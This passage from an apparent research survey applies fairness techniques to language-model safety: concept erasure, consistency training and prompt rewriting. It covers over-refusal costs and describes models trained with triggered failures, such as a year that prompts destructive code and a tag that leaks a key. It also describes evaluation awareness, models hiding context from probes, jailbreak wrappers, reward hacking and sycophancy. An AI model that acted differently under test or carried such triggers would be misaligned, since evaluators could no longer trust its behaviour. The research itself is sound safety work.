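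A year later, Elazar joined four other researchers in questioning what the new probes had found. Their paper, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), repeated the experiments on gender and age and then tested the trained probes on text from other sources. After erasure, the gender probe was right 53.7% of the time on tweets from the original collection, but between 48.3% and 52.6% of the time on five other collections, including another Twitter sample built the same way. Probe accuracy fell further for the classifier without erasure, where the age probe went from 67.9% on the original collection to at most 51.0% on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned chance patterns in one dataset, which wouldn't bias decisions about new text.

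The one exception was the age probe for the erased model, which still scored 55.1% on blogs. The reply also left out race, which had leaked the most. It tested the old probes on new text without training new ones there, so it showed that the original clues didn't transfer, but a new probe might have found others. Even so, the objection applies to a developer who trains a probe on one safety benchmark and one set of chat logs. The probe may learn how that benchmark formats its questions, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence of how well the model can recognize any other test.

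### How erasure can make a fair model unfair

A probe can also mislead by relying on the wrong feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studied gradient reversal and null-space projection. Null-space projection works on a model that has already been trained. It trains a linear probe to predict the attribute, deletes the direction that the probe uses from the representation, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds.

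A linear probe trained to leave the widest possible margin between the two groups may, provably, use features of the main task even when the attribute's own features identify it perfectly. If a task feature also helps separate the cases nearest the boundary, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the trained probe uses it.

Two numbers are enough to show the damage. Suppose a model represents each question by m, which is higher for more harmful questions, and p, which is 1 in the chat and −1 in the workspace. The model refuses whenever m is positive and ignores p, so context has no effect on it. Because harmful questions are more common in the chat, a probe for context learns to use 0.6m + 0.8p. Deleting that direction turns m into

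0.64m − 0.48p

The erasure has created the dependence on context that it was supposed to prevent. A harmful question with m = 0.5 now has a value of −0.16 in the chat, where the model answers it, and 0.80 in the workspace, where the model refuses it.

Kumar and colleagues looked for this effect in classifiers built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They trained "clean" classifiers on data in which the unwanted attribute never varied, so using it could not improve their predictions. A sound method should not change such a classifier. On a dataset of sentence pairs, where the attribute was the presence of words like "never", null-space projection eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between attribute and label except zero. On tweets, with gender or race as the attribute, accuracy fell below 60%.

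Stopping the erasure early can be worse than finishing it. In an artificial task, the attribute could be changed directly in the text to see how the classifier responded. When 80% of the examples fit the correlation, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds of projection. By then, changing the attribute shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure began. Gradient reversal also made a classifier that had not used the attribute start to use it. When classifiers already used the attribute, gradient reversal made them rely on it less in one dataset and made no significant difference in the others.

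These results weaken two common inferences that a model uses an attribute. A successful probe isn't enough evidence, because the information may be present without affecting any decision, or the probe may be detecting the task label. A drop in accuracy after erasure isn't enough either, because the clean classifiers also lost accuracy. The proofs, unlike the experiments, assume a fixed representation and simple linear classifiers.

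### A guarantee against linear probes

*LEACE* (2023) introduces an erasure method of the same name that needs no trained probe. It rests on a theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess at the attribute if and only if every group has the same average representation. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average representation. With convex losses, the usual kind in training, varying the predictions within a group around their average can't reduce the expected loss. A probe therefore can't do better than giving everyone the same prediction when the group averages are equal, but it can use any difference between them.

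To make the averages equal, LEACE transforms each representation x into

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here W rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the directions correlated with the attribute (at most one when there are two contexts), and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, this edit changes the representation least on average. The same work proposes applying it to every layer in turn for deep networks.

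The guarantee is narrow. Suppose one internal number is 0 for every workspace question, 1 for half the chat questions and −1 for the other half. Its average is 0 in both contexts, so LEACE would change nothing. But a rule that checks whether the number is 0 identifies the context every time. Even a cutoff at 0.5 is right for 75% of a balanced set, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns average loss, not the number of correct guesses. Later layers of a language model are not linear and could apply either rule.

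Making the averages equal also conflicts with recognizing harm when base rates differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved this as a version of the conflict between independence and separation. In the running example, suppose a risk score averages 1 for harmful questions and 0 for harmless ones in both contexts. Its overall average is then 0.40 in the chat and 0.10 in the workspace, so the score carries some information about the context. Erasure has to make the two overall averages equal. If harmful questions still score one point above harmless ones within each context, chat questions must average 0.30 less than workspace questions of the same kind. A single refusal threshold will then be more lenient in the chat, where harmful questions are more common.

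He and colleagues tested LEACE on image models, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has already been treated. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without. After erasure, a probe detected tubes less accurately than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. An auditor might accept that result as proof of success, but probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

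Their own variant, like the training method in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, removes only the differences between groups that share a label. It recovered most of the accuracy that simple linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and it leaked about as much information about the attribute within each diagnosis as LEACE did. Applying it to refusal would require labels for both harm and context.

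### Erasing the signs of a test from a language model

Santos-Grueiro used gradient reversal to try to erase the difference between testing and deployment from a model's representation. The paper calls these settings "regimes" and the method "regime-blind fine-tuning." The motivation was the information bound from the previous section, by which a model's behavior can differ less between settings if less information about the setting reaches its decision.

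The training objective has the same form as the one for tweets. The first term rewards the model for producing the target answer, and the second penalizes it when a probe can identify the setting. The probe is a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, and its input is the model's last-layer representation at the final word or word fragment. Training changes only small sets of weights added to the original model.

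Santos-Grueiro used one model from each of two families, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a LLaMA model with 8 billion, and set out to induce three failures in each:

- **Sycophancy.** The model says that the Earth is a sphere if the user's profile reads "Scientist", and that it is flat if the profile reads "Flat Earther".
- **Insecure code.** The model writes an ordinary database query if the prompt gives the year as 2025, and adds a command that deletes data if the year is 2026.
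- **Data leakage.** The model reveals a secret key if the prompt contains a debugging tag.

In the main experiment, the strength of the reversal rose steadily from zero over 80 training steps. The table lists the outcomes and the numerical strength of the reversal.

| Failure | Model | What happened to the failure | Could the probe still identify the context? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Qwen | Stopped only at about 1.0 | Not from about 0.5 onward |
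| Sycophancy | LLaMA | Stopped at about 0.375, then returned | Yes at 0.375, but not at much higher strength |
| Insecure code | Qwen | Never stopped | Yes, almost perfectly throughout |
| Insecure code | LLaMA | Stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returned | The paper contradicts itself |
| Data leakage | Qwen | Stopped at about 0.83 | Not from about 0.83 onward |
| Data leakage | LLaMA | Stopped between about 0.44 and 0.63, returned, then stopped again | Yes, with accuracy that rose and fell |

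Only data leakage on Qwen matched the theory, with the failure ending when the probe stopped detecting the context. On LLaMA, all three failures returned under stronger pressure. Santos-Grueiro suggests that the model re-encoded the context in a form that the probe missed, and says the method makes context-dependent behavior harder but doesn't eliminate it.

### How much the six outcomes can support

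The paper's descriptions of its results don't always match. For insecure code on LLaMA, the main text and a summary table report that the probe could still identify the context when the failure stopped, but according to a figure caption, the probe performed near chance. This discrepancy matters because the paper uses that case as its main example of behavior changing while the representation stays readable. The probe results for sycophancy on LLaMA only seem inconsistent, because one table covers the whole run and another covers only the period when the failure was absent.

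The scoring is a more serious problem. Each failure rate comes from a single prompt, and the model always chose its most likely next word, so it gave the same answer every time and the rate could only be 0% or 100%. The paper describes sudden drops from one to the other as "stability cliffs", but this measurement could not have shown a gradual change.

The paper scored answers with simple word searches. For sycophancy, an answer failed if it contained "flat" or "plane", and it counted as correct if it contained a string such as "round" or "spher". The sentence "The Earth is a round planet" meets both conditions, because "planet" contains "plane". The results list the untreated Qwen model as both failing and correct. According to the appendix, both scores came from the same prompt, so the answer must have contained strings from both lists. It may therefore have been a correct answer that the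 paper counted as sycophantic.

In the data leakage experiment, none of the training examples printed in the appendix contains the secret key, so they can't have taught a model to reveal it. Either the description omits a step or the actual training data differed from the printed examples.

Santos-Grueiro recognized that when pressure rises steadily during a run, a failure that returns late may do so because of the stronger pressure or because of the additional training. Additional training is a plausible cause for sycophancy and insecure code, where training on the target answers reinforced the failure throughout. The paper therefore describes further runs at a fixed strength, but it gives no results from them. Most of the chosen strengths would also have been uninformative, because only two of the six fall in a range where the first experiment had found the failure absent. Sycophancy on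 Qwen, for example, stopped at a strength of about 1.0, but its fixed run used 0.06.

The contexts in these experiments were stand-ins for the difference between tests and real use. Each was one visible item in a short prompt (a profile, a year or a tag), and in two of the three experiments it fully determined the target answer. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, attribute and label were perfectly correlated, which is the hardest case for erasure. Real tests differ from real use in many small ways, and a safety-trained model should give the same answer in both. Training wouldn't reward different answers there, so erasure might be easier, but there would also be more clues to hide, which might make it harder. The clearest result is the failure on Qwen, where the method didn't hide even a single number in a prompt from its own probe.

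### Whether models represent being tested

Erasing the signs of a test makes sense only if models represent them. The August 2026 study *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* gives better evidence on whether they do. It reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 experiment by Hua and three other researchers. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. The study subtracted the average representation of one version from that of the other to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their representations lay along that direction.

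The new prompts were real user messages and questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The direction separated the two in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is chance). Random directions did worse. In some models the AUROC depended heavily on the layer, and in the Olmo models it fell below chance at several layers. User messages and benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the pairs used to find the direction were matched on them. The study does cite a warning that probes of this kind can respond to the format of a prompt.

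The distinction doesn't come from safety training alone. In the Olmo models, whose earlier versions were available to examine, the direction already separated the prompts before any post-training. The first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers, strengthened the separation and changed the direction. Later stages left the direction almost unchanged.

It is less clear whether the representation affects behavior. The study measured only whether a model's output mentioned or adapted to being tested, and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of either. Prompts that a model represented as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce such outputs. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than with random directions.

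The researchers also added the direction to the representation in four models while each was writing, which pushed the representation toward the test side. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score for awareness of testing rose by about 1.5 in the smaller Qwen model, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger Olmo model. In the larger Qwen model the effect was irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. The direction can influence what a model writes, but the largest pushes were about as big as the representation itself, so they don't show that the direction has this effect in normal use. Pushing the other way made little difference because the scores were already near zero.

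None of this measures refusal. The study does cite Hua and colleagues, who found that a similar intervention made a model behave more as it would in deployment, which is closer to what a safety tester needs to know.

### Which fairness findings reappeared

The clearest result to reappear was the weak link between probes and behavior. Kumar and colleagues showed that a representation can contain information that a classifier doesn't use. In the August 2026 study, all six models represented the difference between tests and real use, but that representation hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test. Regime-blind fine-tuning seems to have produced mismatches in both directions. On Qwen, sycophancy continued after the probe failed, and on LLaMA it stopped while the probe still worked. These two cases add little evidence because of the scoring.

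Elazar and Goldberg's main finding hasn't had a fair test on language models. They trained a new probe after erasure had finished, while Santos-Grueiro reports only the accuracy of the probe that took part in training. In the tweet experiments, the training probe's accuracy was close to chance, but a new probe could still recover race 63% of the time. A new probe might likewise have recovered the context in the runs where Santos-Grueiro's probe failed.

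Barrett and colleagues' objection applies less well to the evidence on how models represent tests. Their probes failed on text from other datasets, but the direction found from 16 matched pairs worked on benchmark questions and user messages that weren't used to find it. Models seem to represent something more general about tests than the quirks of one dataset.

None of these experiments erased context from a model that was deciding whether to refuse harmful requests, so the damage that Kumar and colleagues found in clean classifiers is only predicted, not shown, for refusal. The theorem of He and colleagues applies without such an experiment, as long as a linear classifier can tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's representation and the share of requests that are harmful differs between contexts. A developer can avoid the conflict the theorem describes by erasing context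 among requests with the same label, or by training on the same requests in every context, which makes that share equal.

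## Experiments that train a model to answer alike across versions of a prompt

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a request the same way in two contexts. This changes the model's behavior directly, whereas erasing context from a representation does so only indirectly.

### Penalizing a change of score

Fairness researchers tried a version of this on classifiers that estimate whether an online comment is toxic. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found that an ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They added a penalty for such differences and called the method counterfactual logit pairing. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so 98% corresponds to a logit of about 3.9 and 2% to −3.9.

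Let g(x) be the logit for comment x, J(x) the ordinary training loss, and x′ a copy of the comment with different identity terms. Training then minimizes

Σ J(x) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the two sentences above, the penalty would be about 7.8λ.

Garg and colleagues used 160,000 Wikipedia comments, swapping 35 identity terms during training and holding out others for testing. They compared logit pairing with two simpler methods: blindness, which replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, and augmentation, which adds swapped copies of comments to the training data with their original labels. The table shows how much, on average, a swap changed the predicted probability for short non-toxic comments from another forum.

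| Training | Terms swapped in training | Held-out terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The stronger penalty removed 99% of the gap for the terms it covered but only 16% for the others. Similarly, a model trained to ignore one kind of role-play may still respond to another.

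Across all comments, accuracy was about the same with every method, and a random toxic comment had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a random non-toxic one. But among comments with identity terms, the classifier with the stronger penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary one had missed. In 27 of the 83, one of the researchers judged that the swap should have changed the score. The classifier also got better at recognizing harmless comments, because it had stopped treating identity terms as evidence of toxicity.

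Separation improved for harmless comments but got worse for toxic ones. The average difference between identity groups in the share of harmless comments recognized fell from 0.084 to 0.041, while the difference in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112. Blindness clearly levelled down, since it gave both example sentences a toxicity score of 61%, moving the one about straight people from almost certainly harmless to probably toxic. Logit pairing gave both sentences 14%.

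### Matching answers or matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. For training, they paired each plain prompt, which makes a harmful request directly, with a wrapped prompt, which surrounds the same request with text meant to get past the model's safety training. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain prompt but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

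Their first method trains on outputs. James Chua and six other researchers had introduced it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. It has three steps:

1. The original model answers the plain prompt, which produces a refusal y.
2. The developer attaches this refusal to the wrapped prompt as the correct answer.
3. Fine-tuning makes the refusal more likely after the wrapped prompt, by minimizing −Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the refusal's t-th word or word fragment.

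If the model gives the first word of the refusal a 5% probability after the wrapped prompt, that word adds 3.0 to the loss. At 90%, it adds 0.1. The answer to the plain prompt is a fixed target here, whereas Garg and colleagues let both scores in a pair move toward each other.

The second method, activation consistency training, matches the model's activations, the internal numbers that make up its representation. Let hₜₗ be the activations at position t of the prompt after layer l. The loss is the average over positions and layers of

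‖hₜₗ(wrapped prompt, current model) − hₜₗ(plain prompt, original model)‖²

The two prompts have different lengths, so the method compares only the stretch of text with which both end. It never uses an answer.

Before training a model this way, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could help. They gave a small model, Gemma 2 2B, questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The share of questions on which the model avoided the user's answer rose from 49% to 86%. Overwriting a single layer raised it only to 65%.

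### The cost in wrongful refusals

Irpan and colleagues then trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash against wrapped harmful requests. They used ClearHarm and WildguardTest to measure how often it answered harmful requests, and XSTest and WildJailbreak to measure how often it refused harmless requests that look harmful. The averages for the untrained model and for the model fine-tuned on an older Gemini model's refusals come from the separate benchmark results in their appendix.

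| Training | Attacks that succeeded, ClearHarm | Attacks that succeeded, average | Harmless requests answered, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Matching outputs | 2.9% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Refusals by an older model | 11.2% | 12.6% | 85.1% |

Output training stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that had worked before, but it raised wrongful refusals from 6.2% to 24.5%. Activation training stopped a third of those attacks and raised wrongful refusals to 11.7%, an increase that could be due to chance because there were only 191 harmless prompts. Combining the two methods gave nearly the same results as output training alone.

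In fairness research, a constraint usually lowers accuracy, but the effect of output training on accuracy depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If half of all requests were harmful, output training would raise accuracy from 68% to 85%. If 1% were harmful, accuracy would fall from 93% to 76%. At the 1% rate, the training would prevent about 5 missed harms per 1,000 requests and cause about 181 additional wrongful refusals, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed harm were at least 35 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. This calculation overstates the number of wrongful refusals in ordinary traffic, where few harmless requests look like attacks.

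The drop in harmless requests answered also has a different cause from the loss in lending, where separation held every group to the accuracy of the worst-predicted one. Consistency and accuracy don't conflict here, since a model that refused exactly the harmful requests in every wrapping would achieve both. The likely cause is the training data. Every wrapped prompt in it was harmful and every target was a refusal, so a model could do well by refusing anything that looked wrapped. Consistent with this explanation, the share of harmless requests answered fell by 12 points on XSTest but by 25 points on WildJailbreak, whose harmless requests imitate the style of attacks.

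If so, developers should be able to limit the increase in refusals of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data would address this problem, and they note that some milder settings cause a smaller increase. The increase also varied between models. On Gemma 3 27B, output training cut the average success rate of attacks from 66.0% to 14.7%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 95.1% to 91.2%.

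### Answers can agree while activations differ

Irpan and colleagues also checked whether the two methods work the same way by tracking both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. Output training raised the activation loss, and activation training hardly reduced the output loss, but both methods made the model less sycophantic.

A small invented example shows how answers can come to agree while activations move apart. Suppose m measures how harmful a request is, and w is 1 for wrapped prompts and 0 for plain ones. The model refuses when m − 2w is positive, so it refuses a request with m = 1 in plain form but answers it when wrapped. Activation training would push w toward 0 for wrapped prompts. Output training could instead create a new internal number v, which is 2 for wrapped prompts and 0 for plain ones, and change the rule to

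m − 2w + v

The wrapping no longer affects the answer. But the two versions of the prompt now differ in both w and v, and the squared distance between their activations has grown from 1 to 5.

Such a model would have learned to compensate for the wrapping, which is less reliable than ignoring it. If a new kind of wrapping activated w but not v, the old failure would return. If training only on refusals raised v to 4, the model would also refuse harmless wrapped requests with m = −1. Nobody has shown that Gemma or Gemini works this way, but the example shows why identical answers on a set of test prompts don't prove that context has no effect on a model's internal computation.

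The activation loss is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares the wrapped prompt in the trained model with the plain prompt in the *original* model. Fine-tuning can shift the activations for both prompts, so the loss can rise even if those activations have moved closer together in the trained model.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, provide evidence that avoids this problem. They added two methods that match other internal quantities. One matches the model's attention, which determines how much each position in the text draws on every other position. The other matches the output of an intermediate step that processes each position separately. For each method, they measured the average direction in which training moved Gemma 3 4B's activations on identical prompts. The three internal methods moved them in similar directions.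 Output training moved them in an unrelated direction at several points in the network and in a partly opposite direction in deeper layers.

However, output training also acted before the last step. When the researchers blocked the shift in activations at any one middle layer, the effect of all four methods almost disappeared. An auditor who looked inside the model would therefore find a change after either kind of training, and would need another test to tell whether the model had stopped using the context or had started to compensate for it.

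### Training on the model's own answers under attack

Training on a fixed refusal also doesn't determine what a model does once an answer has started differently, as Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) proved in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the next word at each point along the prescribed refusal. Two models that agree at all those points therefore have the same training loss, even if one always refuses after a certain compliant opening and the other never does.

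Ordinary tests can miss the difference. If the models begin with that opening 1% of the time, their overall refusal rates can differ by at most one percentage point. But an attacker who can supply the opening words would always get a refusal from one and never from the other. The proof assumes that a model's behavior at each point can vary independently of the rest. Real networks use the same weights at every point, so training on refusals may still help after a compliant opening, though this isn't guaranteed.

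A newer form of consistency training covers these cases by letting the model produce its own answer to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy that sees only the plain prompt then scores each word. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use the difference

log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, trained model) − log p(yₜ | plain prompt, frozen copy)

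at every word yₜ, given the words before it. If the trained model gives a compliant word a probability of 60% and the frozen copy gives it 1%, the difference is 4.1, and training makes that word less likely. The correction therefore applies to the mistakes the model is currently making.

Averaged over three model families, this reduced the rate at which models adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for training on fixed answers. Han and colleagues also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, and the new method withstood nearly 99% of these attacks. According to the abstract, the older method withstood 87%, but according to the introduction, 87% of attacks against it succeeded, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The older method also lowered some models' general abilities, in one case by 28 points on a mathematics test, while the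 new one largely avoided this. The three tests of general ability covered science, mathematics and following instructions, and did not measure wrongful refusals.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues developed a similar method and measured wrongful refusals. Their training included ordinary, harmless conversations on which the model had to keep its original behavior. On two models, attacks succeeded less often than with an earlier defense, and the trained models could still refuse after a compliant opening. But wrongful refusals remained a problem. Adding everyday conversations may not be enough to prevent them if none resemble attacks.

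### Consistent but wrong

All these methods assume that the model handles the plain prompt correctly. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, so they removed every pair in which the model had answered the plain harmful request.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of plain harmful requests. If training made it perfectly consistent, it would refuse the same 90% in every context. This would help against an attacker who can try many contexts. But the model would also answer the other 10% everywhere, including in contexts where it used to refuse them.

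*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), by Pres, Li and colleagues, treats this as a general feature of such objectives. They argue that developers should train models on relations between answers as well as on individual answers, and propose maximizing

L + λ E[φ]

Here L measures how good the individual answers are, and φ is 0 when a group of related answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't. Without L, a model could get the best possible score by complying with every request or by refusing every request. Garg and colleagues' penalty has this form, with the ordinary loss as L. Irpan and colleagues instead have to rely on removing badly handled pairs to guard against such models.

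In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when the starting behavior is bad. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four known flaws, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the average change in how often each flaw appeared, in percentage points, for the two methods that use pairs of prompts. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

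| Flaw | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on a narrow kind of bad advice) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy became less common in only 2 of the 20 runs with activation training and in 7 of the 20 with output training, though the latter result could be chance. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behavior that varies a lot from one answer to the next and strengthens behavior that is stable. In support, they found that answers with reward hacking differed about ten times as much between two models as sycophantic answers did.

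They attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues, whose training reduced sycophancy, to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues used models that usually answered plain prompts honestly, while these models were already sycophantic, often even in their answers to plain prompts. This can't be the whole explanation for the methods that use pairs, because in the example they print, the plain prompt asks for a calculation and mentions no opinion that the model could agree with. The amplification was also nearly absent in models that had already been through ordinary post-training, as most chatbots have. It averaged −0.2 points in those models, compared with +19.8 in models without that training.

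In the same study, the average score for harmful compliance on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterward. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs, although none of the training was meant to change how the models handled harmful requests. Part of the increase may reflect more competent answers, since the benchmark also gives low scores to answers that comply but are useless.

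Gautam and colleagues found similar side effects when they trained Gemma 3 27B against one problem and tested it on others. One problem was that the model wrote answers resembling emotional distress after a user repeatedly rejected its work. Output training nearly eliminated this, but the success rate of attacks on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone who keeps pressing for a harmful answer.

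Training on attacks had the opposite pattern. It reduced a measure of sycophancy by more than half, although the training data included no examples of sycophancy. The success rate of attacks, however, rose slightly, from 49% to 51%. On the same benchmark, Irpan and colleagues had used output training to cut the success rate from 76.4% to 11.0% for a model of the same name and size. The two results can't be compared directly, because the success rates already differed before training.

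### Rewriting the prompt at test time

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of each training example with a different context. With unlimited data and perfect rewriting, the model would see every variation and learn to ignore the context. Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, explain why replacing the context of each prompt doesn't achieve the same thing.

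Rewriting a prompt can change more than its context. Suppose a role-play prompt describes a character opening a safe, without saying which safe. A program that turns it into a plain question might produce one about safes in general, which the model answers, or one about a particular safe, which the model refuses. If the same request had been a plain question naming that safe, the rewrite would have kept the name and the model would always have refused. The answer still depends on the original context, even though the model never saw it. Averaging over several new contexts doesn't solve this, because the difference comes from the detail missing from the role-play prompt.

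Cotta and Maddison propose a more achievable goal called *stratified invariance*. It adds a variable V, which records something about the case that rewriting must preserve, such as the particular safe. In the notation of the earlier sections, the condition is

P(f(X(z)) = y | V = v) = P(f(X(z′)) = y | V = v)

for all contexts z and z′, all decisions y and all values v. In words, changing the context doesn't change how often each decision occurs among cases with the same V. If V is the same for every case, this only requires equal overall rates when contexts are assigned at random. If V captures everything else that affects the decision, it becomes counterfactual invariance.

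Researchers can also check stratified invariance against ordinary data if V accounts for every common cause of the context and the decision, and if every context occurs for every value of V. Stratified invariance is then equivalent to f(X) ⊥ Z | V, which is separation when V is the true label and independence when V is constant.

Cotta and Maddison also proved that a certain rewriting procedure guarantees stratified invariance. The procedure picks a new context at random, independently of the original one, and draws a version of the prompt that fits the new context, the original text and V. Among cases with the same V, the rewritten prompts then have the same distribution whatever the original context was, so the model's decisions do too. The proof assumes a program that can recover the original context and rewrite prompts with exactly the right probabilities, which no language model is known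 to do.

In practice, a language model removes the context, adds a random one and makes a prediction. It usually does this three times, and the majority answer is used. In tests with three models on tasks such as judging toxicity and predicting occupations from biographies, this method reduced bias in 23 of 27 combinations of model and task. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced bias in 13, and the best of six instructions to be fair did so in 14. The average loss in F1, a measure of accuracy that also counts rare categories, was at most 0.05, and the worst loss was 0.10, on toxic comments.

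In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) worked out how to combine the predictions for the different versions. Suppose role-play makes up 30% of the harmful prompts in a model's training data and 10% of the harmless ones. Under their assumptions, role-play triples the odds that the model assigns to harm. A request whose content alone implies a 50% chance of harm will score 75% as role-play and about 44% in plain form. The simple average of the two scores is 59%, which is higher than the 50% that the content implies.

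Each form's weight should be its share of the training prompts with that content. Here the weights are 20% for role-play and 80% for plain prompts, which gives 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 43.75% = 50%. These weights are hard to know without the training data, but Matton and colleagues proved that averaging with any fixed weights ranks requests in the same order as the best invariant score. A developer could therefore use the simple average and choose a refusal threshold by testing, although the score would not be calibrated.

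They tested this on six small models that graded solutions to math problems while the user stated an opinion, which was usually misleading. Without rewriting, a correct solution had an 11% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one. The simple average raised this to 61%, and the method of Cotta and Maddison raised it to 55%. Random scoring would give 50%, so removing the user's influence did not make the models good at grading.

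Neither team tested refusals, where rewriting the prompt would be harder. Matton and colleagues could insert or replace one known sentence, but an attacker chooses the text around a harmful request and can spread the request across it. The rewriting program would have to find the whole request before moving it to another context. If it missed part of the request, the model would receive a less harmful prompt than the one the attacker sent.

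## Experiments that penalise differences in performance between contexts

Consistency training usually needs a good answer to at least one version of each prompt. A developer who has only a score for each context, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, can penalize differences between the scores instead. Fairness researchers have long used such penalties and know that their main weakness is levelling down, in which the model reduces the penalty by getting worse in the context where it does better, rather than by improving in the other.

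### Levelling down in fairness

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. A developer can make the system label more Black patients as high-risk. This causes more false alarms, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. If a gap remains once there are too many false alarms, the developer can close it by relabeling some white patients as low-risk. This would leave more white patients with undetected cancer without helping any Black patients.

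Training methods tend to do this without anyone intending it, because they search for the equal solution that loses the least accuracy. Suppose the system relabels 100 Black patients with a 45% risk as high-risk. It was wrong about 45 of them and is now wrong about 55, so the change adds 10 errors. Once it has relabeled all such patients, the next group might have a 30% risk, and relabeling 100 of those adds 40 errors. Relabeling 100 white patients with a 55% risk as low-risk adds only 10, so closing the rest of the gap that way loses less accuracy.

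Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both narrowed gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's results. Developers can easily miss this because they usually report the size of the gap rather than each group's results.

Levelling down can go further and harm both groups. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained networks to recognize 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses or gray hair, in photographs of celebrities. The groups were people labeled male and everyone else. To the ordinary loss they added λ times

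(average score in group 1 − average score in group 2)²

where both averages cover only photographs that really show the attribute. The table gives the share of those photographs that the networks recognized, averaged over the attributes.

| Training | Better group | Worse group | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 73.88% | 61.34% | 12.54 points |
| With the penalty | 56.11% | 52.34% | 3.77 points |

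The penalty reduced unfairness by 70% on the usual measure, but the networks became worse at finding the attributes in both groups. The gap in overall accuracy grew from 4.3 to 6.6 points because accuracy fell in the group where it was already lower and hardly changed in the other.

Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the size of modern networks. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so it makes few errors on them in either group and the penalty has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears on new images, where the network generalizes better for one group than for the other. A penalty computed on training images can't fix that difference in generalization, but it can narrow the gap by making the network worse overall. Large language models can fit a small set of training requests just as closely, so a developer should measure gaps in refusal on requests the model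 hasn't seen.

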